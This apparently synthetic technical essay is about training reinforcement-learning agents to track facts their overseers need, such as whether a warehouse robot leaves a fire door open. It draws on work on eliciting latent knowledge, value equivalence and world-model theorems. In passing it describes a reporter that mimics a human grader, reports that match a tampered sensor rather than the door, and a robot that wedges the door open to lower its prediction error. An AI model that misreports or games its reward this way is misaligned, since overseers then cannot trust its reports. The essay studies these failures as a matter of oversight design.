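# Training Agents to Predict What Their Overseers Need to Know

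## Why an agent's honest answer can be missing rather than withheld

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, which can be a program or a robot, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that its later actions earn more reward. Besides the total reward, the agent's overseers usually want to know what happened along the way, such as whether the agent damaged something or left a hazard behind. They can ask the agent or try to read the answer from its internal state. Both methods require the agent to have this information, which an agent trained only on reward may lack.

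A hypothetical warehouse robot carries parcels to a loading bay and earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time. On its route, it pushes through a fire door that sometimes fails to swing shut behind it. The robot passes through at the same speed whether the door is open or shut, so the door never affects its score. At the end of the shift, the overseer asks whether the robot left the door open. The state of the door is an *overseer-relevant variable*, a fact that the people supervising an agent want to know, whether or not it affects the agent's reward.

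The robot's *policy* is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. Its *value function* estimates the reward still to come, which is roughly the number of parcels it can still expect to deliver on time. Its *world model* is whatever it has learned that lets it predict how its surroundings respond to its actions, whether or not that is a separate component. In a neural network, these often share a *trunk*, which turns camera images and other inputs into an internal state, a long list of numbers. Small *heads* on top of the trunk each produce one kind of output, such as the next action or the value estimate. A *readout* is a small decoder that turns the internal state into an answer, and it is lightweight if it needs little computation and few labelled examples.

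### Why honesty looks nearly free

An agent that acts well must already have worked out the facts that good action depends on. If so, its designers don't need to teach it those facts again to get honest reports. Most of the work is already done, so they can attach a readout to the trunk and train the readout on some questions with known answers.

*A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* sets out this hope. The developers train one AI on a task, such as making money, and at the same time on questions about the world that people can answer reliably. If the AI buys a stock because it expects a merger, its answers should mention the merger. If it inferred the merger from a month of talks between executives, its answers should mention the talks too. This requirement covers only what the AI knows *and uses for the task*. The post also notes that an AI can instead score well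 on the training questions by predicting what a human would say, and that an AI whose task already involves predicting people has most of the machinery for that.

The best-known setting for this hope is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report facts it has inferred but its overseers cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. A predictor learns from camera images what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and a search picks the actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those actions would look good only because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. So the developers add a second head, the reporter, which shares the predictor's computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train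 it on cases simple enough for people to label with confidence. Those labels fit equally well a reporter that translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms and one that infers what a person would conclude from the video, which gives wrong answers when the video is misleading. The paper calls this second kind of reporter the human simulator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls it the *evaluation simulator*, since the grader need not be human, and proves that feedback on behaviour alone cannot rule it out with certainty.

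The predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its computation, because otherwise it could not correctly predict that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has rigged the picture. Predicting the output of a rich sensor requires modeling a great deal of the world, whether or not anyone wants that. For example, a warehouse robot that had to predict its own camera images would need to keep track of whether the fire door is open, if only because that changes what the camera shows when the robot turns around.

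The actual robot has no such duty. Christiano and colleagues do allow for agents like it. Their formal problem statement lists a reinforcement learning loss among the possible starting points, and they grant in a footnote that a realistic vault system might add a learned policy and value function. But they also list informal signs that a model really "knows" a fact, though not as necessary conditions. One sign is that the fact matters to the loss, so that the best output would change if the fact were different. Whether the fire door is open doesn't matter to the robot's loss. If the robot answers "no" while the door is open, it is far from clear that it had any knowledge to elicit.

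### How the fire door drops out

MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, illustrates how little a strong agent has to predict. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three learned functions:

$$s^0=h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad r^k,s^k=g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k),\qquad p^k,v^k=f_\theta(s^k)$$

The function $h$ compresses the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$ into an internal state $s^0$. The function $g$ takes an imagined action $a^k$ and produces the predicted reward $r^k$ and the next internal state. From each internal state, $f$ predicts a policy $p^k$ and a value $v^k$. MuZero then searches over imagined sequences of actions and picks a good one. Training adjusts all three functions together to reduce a single loss:

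$$\ell_t(\theta)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k_t)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k_t)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k_t)\Big]+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here $u$ is the reward that actually arrived, $z$ is an estimate of the total reward from that point on, $\pi$ is the policy that the search produced, and the last term discourages large weights. No term contains the observations. Schrittwieser and colleagues state that the internal state need not match the true state of the environment or hold enough information to reconstruct the screen, and they consider this an advantage because the model has less information to maintain. MuZero matched a program with access to the rules at Go, chess and shogi, so leaving this information out did not hurt its performance much in those games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still teaches the design as an alternative to a simulator that predicts pixels.

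If the warehouse robot had the same design, its trunk might not record whether the door is open. When two moments differ only in the door, the same actions lead to the same parcel arrival times, so reward, value and best action match at every imagined step. The trunk can therefore map both moments to the same internal state without increasing its prediction error. (This is a case of value equivalence, where two different models give the same planning updates.) Even if the camera clearly showed the open door, the loss would not penalise the trunk for discarding that information.

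This shows that training allows the robot to lose information about the door, not that it will. Networks can carry information they don't need to minimize their loss. The door's irrelevance is also a bit artificial. In a real warehouse, an open fire door might trip an alarm that stops the conveyor. The door would then affect the parcels, so training would put some pressure on the trunk to track it.

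There is also a theorem that seems to come to the optimist's rescue. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each made of up to $n$ sub-goals in sequence, with a failure rate of at most $\delta$ relative to the best possible agent. They prove that the agent's choices alone determine an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in its environment, with

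$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways. The agent's choice is evidence about which way is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices determine the probabilities. Agents that are good at long and varied tasks therefore contain a world model, even if nobody built one in.

But the theorem covers agents that can pursue goals about any part of their environment, such as "shut the fire door, then fetch the parcel". The robot has only one goal, and success at it doesn't show whether the robot could control the door. The bound is also loose for rare events. If the door sticks open once in a hundred passes, and an agent handles goals of up to 51 steps with a failure rate of 10%, the permitted error is about 0.021. A model in which the door never sticks is off by only 0.01, so it falls within the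 bound. Richens and colleagues note this problem with rare transitions. They also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model, and they leave open what an agent must learn about things it cannot fully observe.

Experimental evidence is mixed. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) uses small tasks to measure separately whether an agent earns reward and whether it learns the facts. Each task is a hidden machine that moves between a few states as symbols arrive. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In principle, the agent can always compute the current state from the symbols it has seen. Allchin trained a linear probe, a very simple readout, to recover that state from the agent's internal features. In one family of machines, where no symbol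 sends two different states to the same state, the probe failed on 86 of 103 agents, although the network was capable of holding the state.

That result is worse for the optimist than it may look, since the hidden state affects the reward in these tasks and agents trained on reward still failed to learn it. But most of the agents that failed to learn the state also earned little reward. High reward without the state was rare, and it did not appear at all in a small trial with language-model agents. So, at least in small networks and according to one independent researcher's preprint, good performance is decent evidence that an agent has learned a fact that matters to its task. The fire door does not matter to the robot's task. The robot can deliver every parcel on time without knowing about the door, so the overseer cannot tell from its delivery record whether it has noticed the door.

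### Missing, buried or misreported

A wrong answer to the overseer about the door could come from any of three faults, each needing a different repair. The fact may be *missing*, meaning the robot's internal state is the same whether the door is open or shut. It may be *buried*, meaning the internal state differs between the two cases but no low-compute readout recovers the difference. Or the robot may have *misreported* it, giving an answer that contradicts what a low-compute readout finds.

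When the fact is missing, honesty itself has nothing to work on. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the one that the agent's own model of the world makes most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if, for every alternative $\hat y$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=y\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)\ \ge\ \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal M^A}(Y=\hat y\mid \mathrm{pa}^D)$$

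where $\mathcal M^A$ is the agent's model and $\mathrm{pa}^D$ is what the agent can observe when it answers. If $\mathcal M^A$ contains no variable for the door, neither side of the inequality has a value. Friedl and colleagues avoid the case by assuming that the agent's model and the true environment share the same variables, and they list among their limitations the puzzle of what an honest answer would even be without that assumption. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in language models, runs into the same wall from the practical side. It measures honesty by comparing a model's statement with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. Both comparisons need a belief. A robot without one is not lying when it answers "no", and rewarding it for candour would not help, because it has nothing to be candid about.

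An agent may represent a fact in a form that is hard to translate into the overseer's terms. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes a human and an AI with different models of the world. The human might think in solid objects, for example, and the AI in small parts that drift between one whole and another. An honest answer then needs a map $c$ from the AI's states to the human's, and $c$ may be very complicated. If a single neuron in the robot tracked the door, the overseer could simply look at it, but a faint pattern across thousands of numbers is much harder to read. Training may then settle on something simpler, such as the evaluation simulator, which predicts what the cameras will show and answers as a person watching the footage would. It fails whenever the footage misleads.

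Most people who worry about dishonest machines have misreporting in mind. For example, a robot's internal state records that a door is open, and a readout that takes little compute can detect this, but the robot says the door is shut because that answer scores better.

### The proposal

The obvious remedy for a missing fact is to make the robot predict it. The designers pick some *auxiliary prediction targets*, quantities that the agent learns to predict in addition to its main task, and add their errors to the loss:

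$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\ell_i(\hat y_i,y_i)$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the agent's prediction of target $i$, $y_i$ is the recorded value, and $\lambda_i$ is the target's weight in the loss. For the fire door, $y$ could come from a contact sensor on the frame during training. Two moments that differ only in the door's state now have different correct predictions, so the loss penalizes a trunk that represents them identically.

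Training the new head to predict the door's state directly addresses the missing fact. It only partly helps with buried facts, because the head makes the door's state easy to read but may not help an overseer who later asks about a blocked sprinkler. It also does not stop misreporting by itself. The head learns to match its labels, so if someone tapes over the contact sensor, the head may achieve low error by predicting the taped sensor's reading rather than the door's actual state.

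Early evidence suggests that training agents to predict what their overseers need to know can work without ruining performance. In one of Allchin's experiments, the agent received an extra signal that revealed the hidden state of a five-state counter 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. When the agent only received the signal, the probe beat always guessing the most common state by 38 percentage points. When the agent also had to predict the signal, the margin rose to 47 points, and reward on episodes longer than those in training rose from 0.61 to 0.80 of the best achievable, though with only five runs and a wide spread. Predicting a signal of pure noise would not help the agent learn the state, because such a signal carries no information about it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes a version of MuZero that also had to reconstruct its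 observations. Its model became slightly more accurate, and its behaviour did not change qualitatively. That result comes from games and may not hold in a warehouse.

Overseers can rely on the door head only after several decisions and tests. Someone should first check whether the robot already models the door, because if it does, the extra training is unnecessary. Someone must also choose the targets and find labels for facts that no sensor records. The designers must decide whether to let the door head's training signal change the trunk or to block it with a *stop-gradient*, which keeps the training signal from one part of a network from changing another part. They must then test whether simple readouts work on questions outside the training set and whether the answers track the door itself or only the label, and measure how many fewer parcels arrive on time. If the overseers penalise or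 block actions based on the predictions, errors in the door head will cause errors in what the robot does. Training can also create a risk that the original robot did not pose. If prediction error feeds into the robot's reward, the robot can improve its score by making the door easier to predict, most easily by wedging it open.

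## Checking whether the agent already models the variable

Every extra prediction target requires labels and computing time and may reduce performance, so designers should add one only for a fact that the agent would otherwise lack. They can partly work out which facts those are from theory. An agent can ignore the fire door and still deliver as many parcels under some conditions, while under others a competent agent must encode how the door behaves. The rest takes experiments, especially with agents built on language models, because their training text already covers fire doors.

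### What planning lets an agent ignore

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a model make no difference to planning. A model in their sense has two parts: the expected reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. A planner uses both to improve its estimate $v$ of how much reward each state leads to. One round of improvement under a policy $\pi$ is called the Bellman operator:

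$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb E_{A\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,S'\sim p(\cdot\mid s,A)}\big[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\big]$$

The operator adds the reward for the next action to the estimated value of the next state, which it multiplies by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less. Applying the operator repeatedly makes any starting estimate converge to the policy's true value function.

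The model affects planning only through this operator. So if two models $m$ and $\tilde m$ give the same updates for every policy in some set $\Pi$ and every function in some set $\mathcal V$, Grimm and colleagues call them *value equivalent* for those sets:

$$\mathcal T_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal T}_\pi v\qquad(\pi\in\Pi,\ v\in\mathcal V)$$

A function in $\mathcal V$ can be any rule that assigns a number to each state, whether or not it relates to reward. For example, it could assign 1 when the fire door is open and 0 when it is shut.

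Adding policies or functions can only shrink the collection of models that are equivalent to the true one, or leave it as it was (their Property 3). If the sets contain every policy and every function, only the true model can survive, and nothing survives if the designers' class of models leaves it out (Property 2). Proposition 2 gives the rate of shrinkage for a world with $|\mathcal S|$ states, $|\mathcal A|$ actions and a known reward. With $m$ policies and $k$ functions, the set $\mathbb P(\Pi,\mathcal V)$ of transition tables that are still value equivalent to the true one satisfies

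$$\dim\big[\mathbb P(\Pi,\mathcal V)\big]\le|\mathcal S|\big(|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|-mk\big)$$

The dimension is how many numbers in the table can still vary independently. The $k$ functions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, and the policies must be independent in a similar sense at each state.

### The warehouse in four states

Suppose the robot's world has only four states, defined by whether the last parcel was on time or late and whether the fire door is open or shut. The robot can drive fast or slowly, and either way it goes through the door. Driving fast delivers the next parcel on time in 90% of cases, and driving slowly in 60%. The door sticks open after 1% of fast passes and 0.1% of slow ones, regardless of whether the parcel is on time. The robot gets its point in any state where the last parcel was on time. "Always fast" and "always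 slow" pick different actions in every state, so they are independent policies and $m=2$.

If $v$ is the same number in all states, every model predicts its expected value correctly, because the probabilities after any action sum to one. With only this constant function, $k=1$ and the formula gives $4(8-2)=24$. This is the number of free probabilities in the whole transition table, which has eight combinations of state and action, each with three probabilities that can be chosen freely and a fourth that follows from them.

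With $\gamma=0.9$ and a robot that always drives fast, the value function of the delivery task is 9.1 in the two on-time states and 8.1 in the two late ones. Adding it makes $k=2$ and leaves $4(8-4)=16$ dimensions free, so getting deliveries exactly right settles only 8 of the 24 numbers.

The table compares the true model with one in which the door never sticks, after a fast pass.

| Next state | True model | Door never sticks |
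|---|---|---|
| On time, door shut | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| On time, door open | 0.009 | 0 |
| Late, door shut | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Late, door open | 0.001 | 0 |
| Expected task value of the next state | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Expected value of "door open" | 0.01 | 0 |

Both models also give 8.7 for a slow pass, so a planner using either one always drives fast. A third model, in which the door sticks open on every pass, would lead to the same choice. None of these planners would lose a parcel by being wrong about the door.

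Adding the function "door open" to $\mathcal V$ means the two models are no longer equivalent, because their Bellman updates for that function differ by $0.9\times0.01=0.009$. With $k=3$, the formula leaves $4(8-6)=8$ dimensions.

Those last eight numbers describe how open doors correlate with late parcels, one number for each combination of state and action. A model can have the right rates of late parcels and open doors and still be wrong about whether the door is open mostly on runs that arrive on time. An overseer who suspects the robot of leaving the door open to arrive on time needs a fourth function, "on time with the door open", which brings the count to zero.

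Training the robot on more delivery tasks would give it no incentive to model the door, even if those tasks had heavier penalties for lateness or a longer time horizon. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding a function to the set puts no new constraint on the model if the function is a weighted sum of those already there (Proposition 1). Any value function that depends only on whether the parcel was on time is a weighted sum of the constant function and the first value function.

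### Planning well takes even less

The one-step condition is stricter than planning requires. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) weakens it. A model is *proper value equivalent* for a set of policies if it gives each policy the right value function, even if single updates of other functions come out wrong. Planning with any model that meets this condition for all policies still produces an optimal policy. The paper also shows, under mild assumptions, that the loss used to train MuZero is an upper bound on a model's error under this condition.

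One of their results nearly covers the fire door case. Suppose the state splits into two parts, $x$ and $y$, and the value of every policy under consideration depends on $x$ alone. Then a model can give $y$ any dynamics without hurting the planning. The one-step version requires the model to get the door right once $\mathcal V$ contains every function. The proper version need not, because it considers only value functions, and here none of them depends on the door.

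The condition concerns the policies as well as the world. Suppose training also evaluates a policy that slows the robot down whenever the door is open. The door still has no effect on parcels by itself, but under this policy an open door leads to more late parcels, so a model has to track the door to predict the policy's value correctly. A speed rule near open doors, or an exploration scheme that happens to react to them, could therefore cause the robot to model the door even if nobody chose it as a target.

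### What competence forces an agent to learn

Richens and colleagues reason in the other direction, from what an agent can do to what it must have encoded. Their theorem covers agents whose success rate on every goal with up to $n$ sub-goals is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable. It bounds the error in estimating each transition probability $P$ from these agents' choices.

The evidence comes from making the robot bet on how often the door will stick open. Before setting off, it must choose one of two opening moves. One commits it to a series of fast passes in which the door sticks open at most $k$ times, and the other to a series in which the door sticks open more than $k$ times. A competent robot picks the more likely outcome, so the value of $k$ at which it switches reveals its estimate of the probability that the door sticks open on a fast pass.

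With a rare event, the bets reveal little unless the series is long. For a side effect of probability 0.01, goals up to 11 sub-goals deep and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}=\sqrt{\frac{2\times0.01\times0.99}{10\times0.9}}\approx0.047$$

which is nearly five times the probability itself. Over ten passes, the chance that the door never sticks is about 90%, so a robot with the true rate in its model bets on "never". So does a robot whose model rules out sticking altogether. Their choices come apart only at 69 passes, where the chance of no sticking first falls below one half. For the general bound to exclude an estimate of zero, the robot would have to handle goals more than 221 sub-goals deep at the same failure rate.

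Agents may do somewhat better than the assumptions suggest. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, yet the average error of the recovered model still shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. That is encouraging for common transitions, but a low average doesn't guarantee a small error on a particular rare one.

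Richens and colleagues don't say this, but one can also infer from their assumptions that the theorem covers only distinctions the agent's goals mention. Suppose every goal the robot can pursue mentions parcels and none mentions the door. In the four-state example, the door has no effect on the parcels, so one can describe the same deliveries as a world with just two states, on time and late. Applied to that world, the theorem guarantees only a good model of lateness.

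Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, prove something close to this inference. They drop the assumption of competence across the board, after showing that a large class of imperfect agents cannot keep any fixed failure rate on goals of unlimited depth. They look instead at goals whose best achievable success rate depends on one transition probability only. An agent that does well on those goals, with $\delta$ below one half, has encoded that probability to within

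$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}P(1-P)$$

For the sticking door with $\delta=0.1$, this bound is about 0.053 at $n=11$, slightly worse than the older one. At $n=51$ it is 0.013, compared with 0.021 for the older bound. Both still exceed 0.01, so a model in which the door never sticks would pass. Lu and colleagues also note that agents in complex environments often succeed with a completely wrong model of dynamics that don't matter to them. Their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so someone would have to measure how often the door sticks before the robot could be certified on it.

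*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves a related theorem that explicitly includes this restriction. The theorem covers agents that stay optimal when their environment changes in many different ways. One can recover from their policies which variables cause which, but only among the ancestors of the utility, meaning the variables that affect the reward directly or through other variables. A door that no delivery depends on is not an ancestor, but would become one if leaving it open tripped an alarm that stopped the conveyor.

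### Short-sighted agents and hidden states

The guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 2 by constructing such an agent whose policy is optimal for any transition probability from 0 to 1, so nobody can learn anything about that probability by watching the agent. An agent with a one-step goal only has to pick the best action, which it can do without estimating how often that action works.

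Their main theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state of the world and never randomises. The robot may not meet either assumption, since its camera faces forward and the door swings behind it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, provided the failure rate is below one half, but gives a looser bound. For the sticking door, with ten repetitions of the pass and a failure rate of 0.1, the error can be as large as about 0.19.

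The agent must encode facts it cannot see, even if every state looks the same to it, a result Cifuentes calls somewhat counterintuitive. This is because the goals refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can be good at them only if its choices reflect which outcome is more probable. It may achieve a goal without ever detecting that it has. If the goals refer to observations instead, the result no longer holds, and an optimal agent need not know the underlying world at all.

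For the warehouse, this matters more than the size of the bound. The goal "leave the door shut" is about the door, but if the warehouse computes the reward from camera footage, as it easily might, the robot's goal becomes making the corridor camera show a shut door. The theorem then doesn't guarantee that the robot's model includes the door, even if the robot is excellent at its job.

### What pretraining changes

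If a language model steers the robot, the model's training text already covers what fire doors are for, why they should stay shut and that they sometimes stick. Loosely speaking, predicting text adds a vast number of functions to $\mathcal V$, many of them about things that people care about but that no delivery reward would include. So designers will seldom need to teach such an agent the concept of an open fire door.

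The overseer's question is about one door on one shift, though, so no training text contains the answer. The agent has to work it out from what it did and saw that day, and sometimes it never receives the evidence it needs. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The state of the computer changes, but the command may print nothing informative. Similarly, the robot doesn't see the door swing behind its camera.

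Language models make some use of the evidence when they do receive it. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tests them on small worlds, such as a line of people who change places. The models answered questions about the updated arrangement better than a system that ignores updates would, though not perfectly.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) reports a harder test, in which an agent had to move unlocked log files into an archive and leave locked files alone. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flipped the lock on a random file and announced which file, but not whether it was now locked. The full history stayed in the prompt, so the agent could always work out which files were locked. When the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B acted without writing out any reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete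 a file hit a locked one. When it reasoned before each action, the rate was between 1.4% and 2.3%. For the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether a given file was locked, without letting them reason first. The answers became less reliable after a file's lock status had changed, and Qwen3-8B's answers leaned towards the old status. Earlier notes made some errors more common. In 75 cases, the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked before a later event locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file 31 times when it could see its notes and 10 times when it could not.

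So a language-model agent can have everything it needs to work out a fact and still not have done so. The locks in the experiment mattered to the task, but delivering parcels gives a robot no reason to think about the door, so it may well do worse on that. The experiment did not test a variable irrelevant to the task.

Larger models seem to need less help tracking hidden state, at least on easy tasks. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave agents in three text games a separate program that tracked the hidden state. When an agent asked where an object was, the program returned the possible places, ranked by probability. Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model they tried, came close to the maximum score in two of the games on its own, and the program made it only slightly faster. In the third, a grid world where the agent sees only the cells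 in front of it, the program helped substantially. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a large enough model may track the state implicitly on easy tasks.

One of their failed runs shows how pretraining can lead an agent to miss an unusual fact. The agent had to heat an egg and put it in the garbage can, but the egg was already in the garbage can at the start of the game. Without the tracking program, Sonnet searched the fridge, countertops, shelves and drawers until it ran out of steps. With the program, it found the egg. Expectations from ordinary text usually help, but overseers ask about side effects because they are departures from the ordinary, such as a fire door that stays open. The comparison favors the program, though, because some of the gain came from the game's own list of possible starting places, which the agent had no way of knowing.

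On this evidence, a target for the general concept is mostly unnecessary after pretraining, but the agent may still need one for the current state of a particular door.

### Deciding whether a target is needed

A simple way to test whether a task depends on a variable is to hide the variable and see whether the score drops. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents that work from a structured record of the episode, which a learned program keeps up to date. The researchers hid one group of fields at a time from the policy. In a household task, hiding which objects were already clean cut the success rate from 0.73 to 0.04, because the agent kept cleaning the same object until it ran out of steps. Hiding the goal had no measurable effect, because the task description already stated it. A drop in the score therefore shows that the task needs the variable, but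 if the score doesn't change, the agent may be getting the same information elsewhere.

An agent may also fail to learn a relevant variable. In Allchin's experiments with counters, where the hidden state is a running remainder, agents trained on reward recovered most of the learnable state when there were two or three possible remainders, but only about a third of it when there were eleven. The same kind of network predicted the state perfectly when trained on it directly.

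For the fire door, the designers could go through these steps:

1. Flip the door in a simulator and rerun the same deliveries. If arrival times don't change and no policy used in training reacts to the door, assume that the reward gives the robot no reason to track it.
2. List the goals that the robot pursues well and count only those that concern the door itself. Goals about camera images of the door don't count. If some goals remain, compare the error that the theorems permit with how often the door sticks.
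3. Check whether any evidence about the door reaches the robot's inputs. If none does, the best possible prediction is the average rate, and a rear-facing camera will help more than a prediction target.
4. Take two episodes in which the inputs differ only in what they reveal about the door, and compare the robot's internal states afterwards. If they are identical, the fact is missing and the robot needs a target.
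5. If the internal states differ, train a small readout on some episodes and try it on others, including moments just after the door has changed. If it works there, skip the target.
6. If the robot runs on a language model, ask about the door on this shift, once with reasoning and once without. If only the reasoned answers are right, having it reason before it reports is cheaper than retraining it.
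7. If the readout fails and reasoning doesn't help, train a copy of the network directly on the door's recorded state. If the copy learns it, add the target. If the copy fails too, look for the fault in the labels, the inputs or the size of the network.

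## Choosing what the agent should predict, and where the labels come from

Suppose the checks show that the robot doesn't track the fire door, and the designers decide to add a target. The overseer's question is in English, but a training loss compares the robot's prediction with a number. The designers have to choose that number, the period it covers, and what the robot does during that period. These choices determine which fact about the door the robot learns.

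### Turning a question into a number

An ordinary value function predicts future reward. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, kept the mathematics but let designers replace the reward with any other signal. The result is a *general value function*, a prediction of the discounted sum of any chosen signal under a chosen policy. Writing $c$ for the signal, their definition is

$$q(s,a;\pi,\gamma,c,z)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T}c(S_k)+z(S_T)\ \Big|\ S_t=s,\ A_t=a,\ A_{t+1:T-1}\sim\pi,\ T\sim\gamma\Big]$$

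The robot starts in state $s$, takes action $a$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. The signal $c$ adds up at every step until the question ends at time $T$, and the final state contributes one last amount, $z$. Each time the robot reaches a state $S$, the question continues with probability $\gamma(S)$. If $\gamma$ is the same in every state and $z$ is zero, the definition reduces to the usual discounted sum, because a later signal counts only if the question has lasted that long:

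$$\mathbb E_\pi\big[c_{t+1}+\gamma c_{t+2}+\gamma^2c_{t+3}+\cdots\big]$$

Sutton and colleagues tested the idea on the Critterbot, a wheeled robot with many sensors. To have it predict how long it had before hitting an obstacle, they set the policy to "always drive forward" and the signal to 1 at every step, and ended the question when the front infrared sensor passed a threshold. The prediction was therefore a number of time steps. They also had the robot predict how long it would take to stop. It learned this on carpet, and its predictions adjusted after the researchers suspended it in the air and again after they put it on a wooden floor.

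Three targets for the warehouse robot could look like this, with one step per second:

| Overseer's question | Signal | Policy | When the question ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the fire door be open at the end of the shift? | Nothing during the shift, then 1 if the door is open | The current delivery policy | At the end of the shift |
| How much damage will the robot do over the next month? | Repair costs, in euros, for damage done in each second | The current delivery policy, kept for a month | After 30 days |
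| Is a person nearby? | 1 if a worker's badge is within two metres | Any, since only the next second counts | After one step (discount 0) |

With *temporal-difference learning*, the robot can learn before the period a question covers is over. A training step moves each prediction towards the next value of the signal plus the discounted prediction one step later. The door head's output is a forecast at the start of each shift, but by the last second it is in effect a report of whether the door is open now, so the same head can also be used to answer an overseer who asks afterwards.

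### When an open door is the robot's doing

The first target covers whether the door will be open, no matter who opened it, but the overseer asked whether *the robot* left it open. To answer that, the designers need a baseline state of the door to compare with what actually happened.

Porters sometimes prop the door open, so it might be open at the end of 5% of shifts even when the robot stays parked. If the figure is 12% when the robot works, the robot raises the rate by 7 percentage points. If the robot also never causes the door to be shut when it would otherwise have been open, then in 7 of every 12 shifts when the robot works and the door ends up open, the door would have been shut without the robot. Even if a head predicted open doors perfectly, treating each one as the robot's doing would be wrong in the other 5.

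The simplest baseline is the state of the door at the start of the shift. Comparing against it attributes everything the porters do to the robot. It can also hide the robot's own contribution. If a worker shuts a door that was open in the morning and the robot reopens it, the comparison shows no change.

Comparing with a parked robot fixes both problems on average. The designers train two general value functions with the same signal, one under the delivery policy and one under a policy of staying parked, and subtract the second prediction from the first. But the second function needs data on what happens when the robot doesn't move, and warehouse operators have little reason to collect that. The comparison can also miss effects the robot caused. If the robot leaves the door open at 11:55 and a porter would have propped it open at noon anyway, the two predictions for the end of the shift match,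 and the robot appears to have had no effect.

For the fire door, the best signal is probably a narrower one that equals 1 if the door was shut when the robot arrived and open ten seconds after it left. This is close to what people mean by leaving a door open. It misses slow effects, such as when the robot loosens a hinge that fails an hour later, so an overseer who worries about those needs another target. The choice of baseline matters even more if the overseers later penalise the robot for predicted side effects.

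### Why a month is hard to learn in one-second steps

With a constant discount $\gamma$, the weights on future signals add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. This sum is called the effective horizon, and it is a rough measure of how many steps ahead a prediction extends. *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) used time steps of about 0.1 seconds and discounts of 0, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9875. Their effective horizons are 1, 5, 20 and 80 steps, which match the time scales listed in the paper, from 0.1 to 8 seconds.

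For a warehouse robot with one-second steps, a discount of 0.99 gives a horizon of

$$\frac{1}{1-0.99}=100\text{ seconds}$$

Damage an hour from now has a weight of about $2\times10^{-16}$ in that prediction, so in practice it doesn't count. A month of 30 days has 2,592,000 seconds. To get a horizon that long, the designers need

$$\gamma=1-\frac{1}{2{,}592{,}000}\approx0.9999996$$

Even this only roughly covers a month, because about 37% of the weight is on damage after day 30. The cutoff in the table avoids that, but then the robot has to track how much of the month remains.

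The long horizon magnifies small errors. If every one-step training target is too high by a tenth of a cent, the prediction ends up 10 cents too high with a discount of 0.99 and 2,592 euros too high with the month-long discount.

Random errors partly cancel, so they do less harm. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) analyses a deterministic chain of states whose final value is known. The error in the predicted value at any point is the sum of the one-step errors from there to the end. If those errors are random and only weakly correlated, their sum grows with the square root of the number of steps. Extending the horizon from 100 seconds to a month then multiplies the error by about 161, even though the average one-step error, which is what the designers see during training, stays the same.

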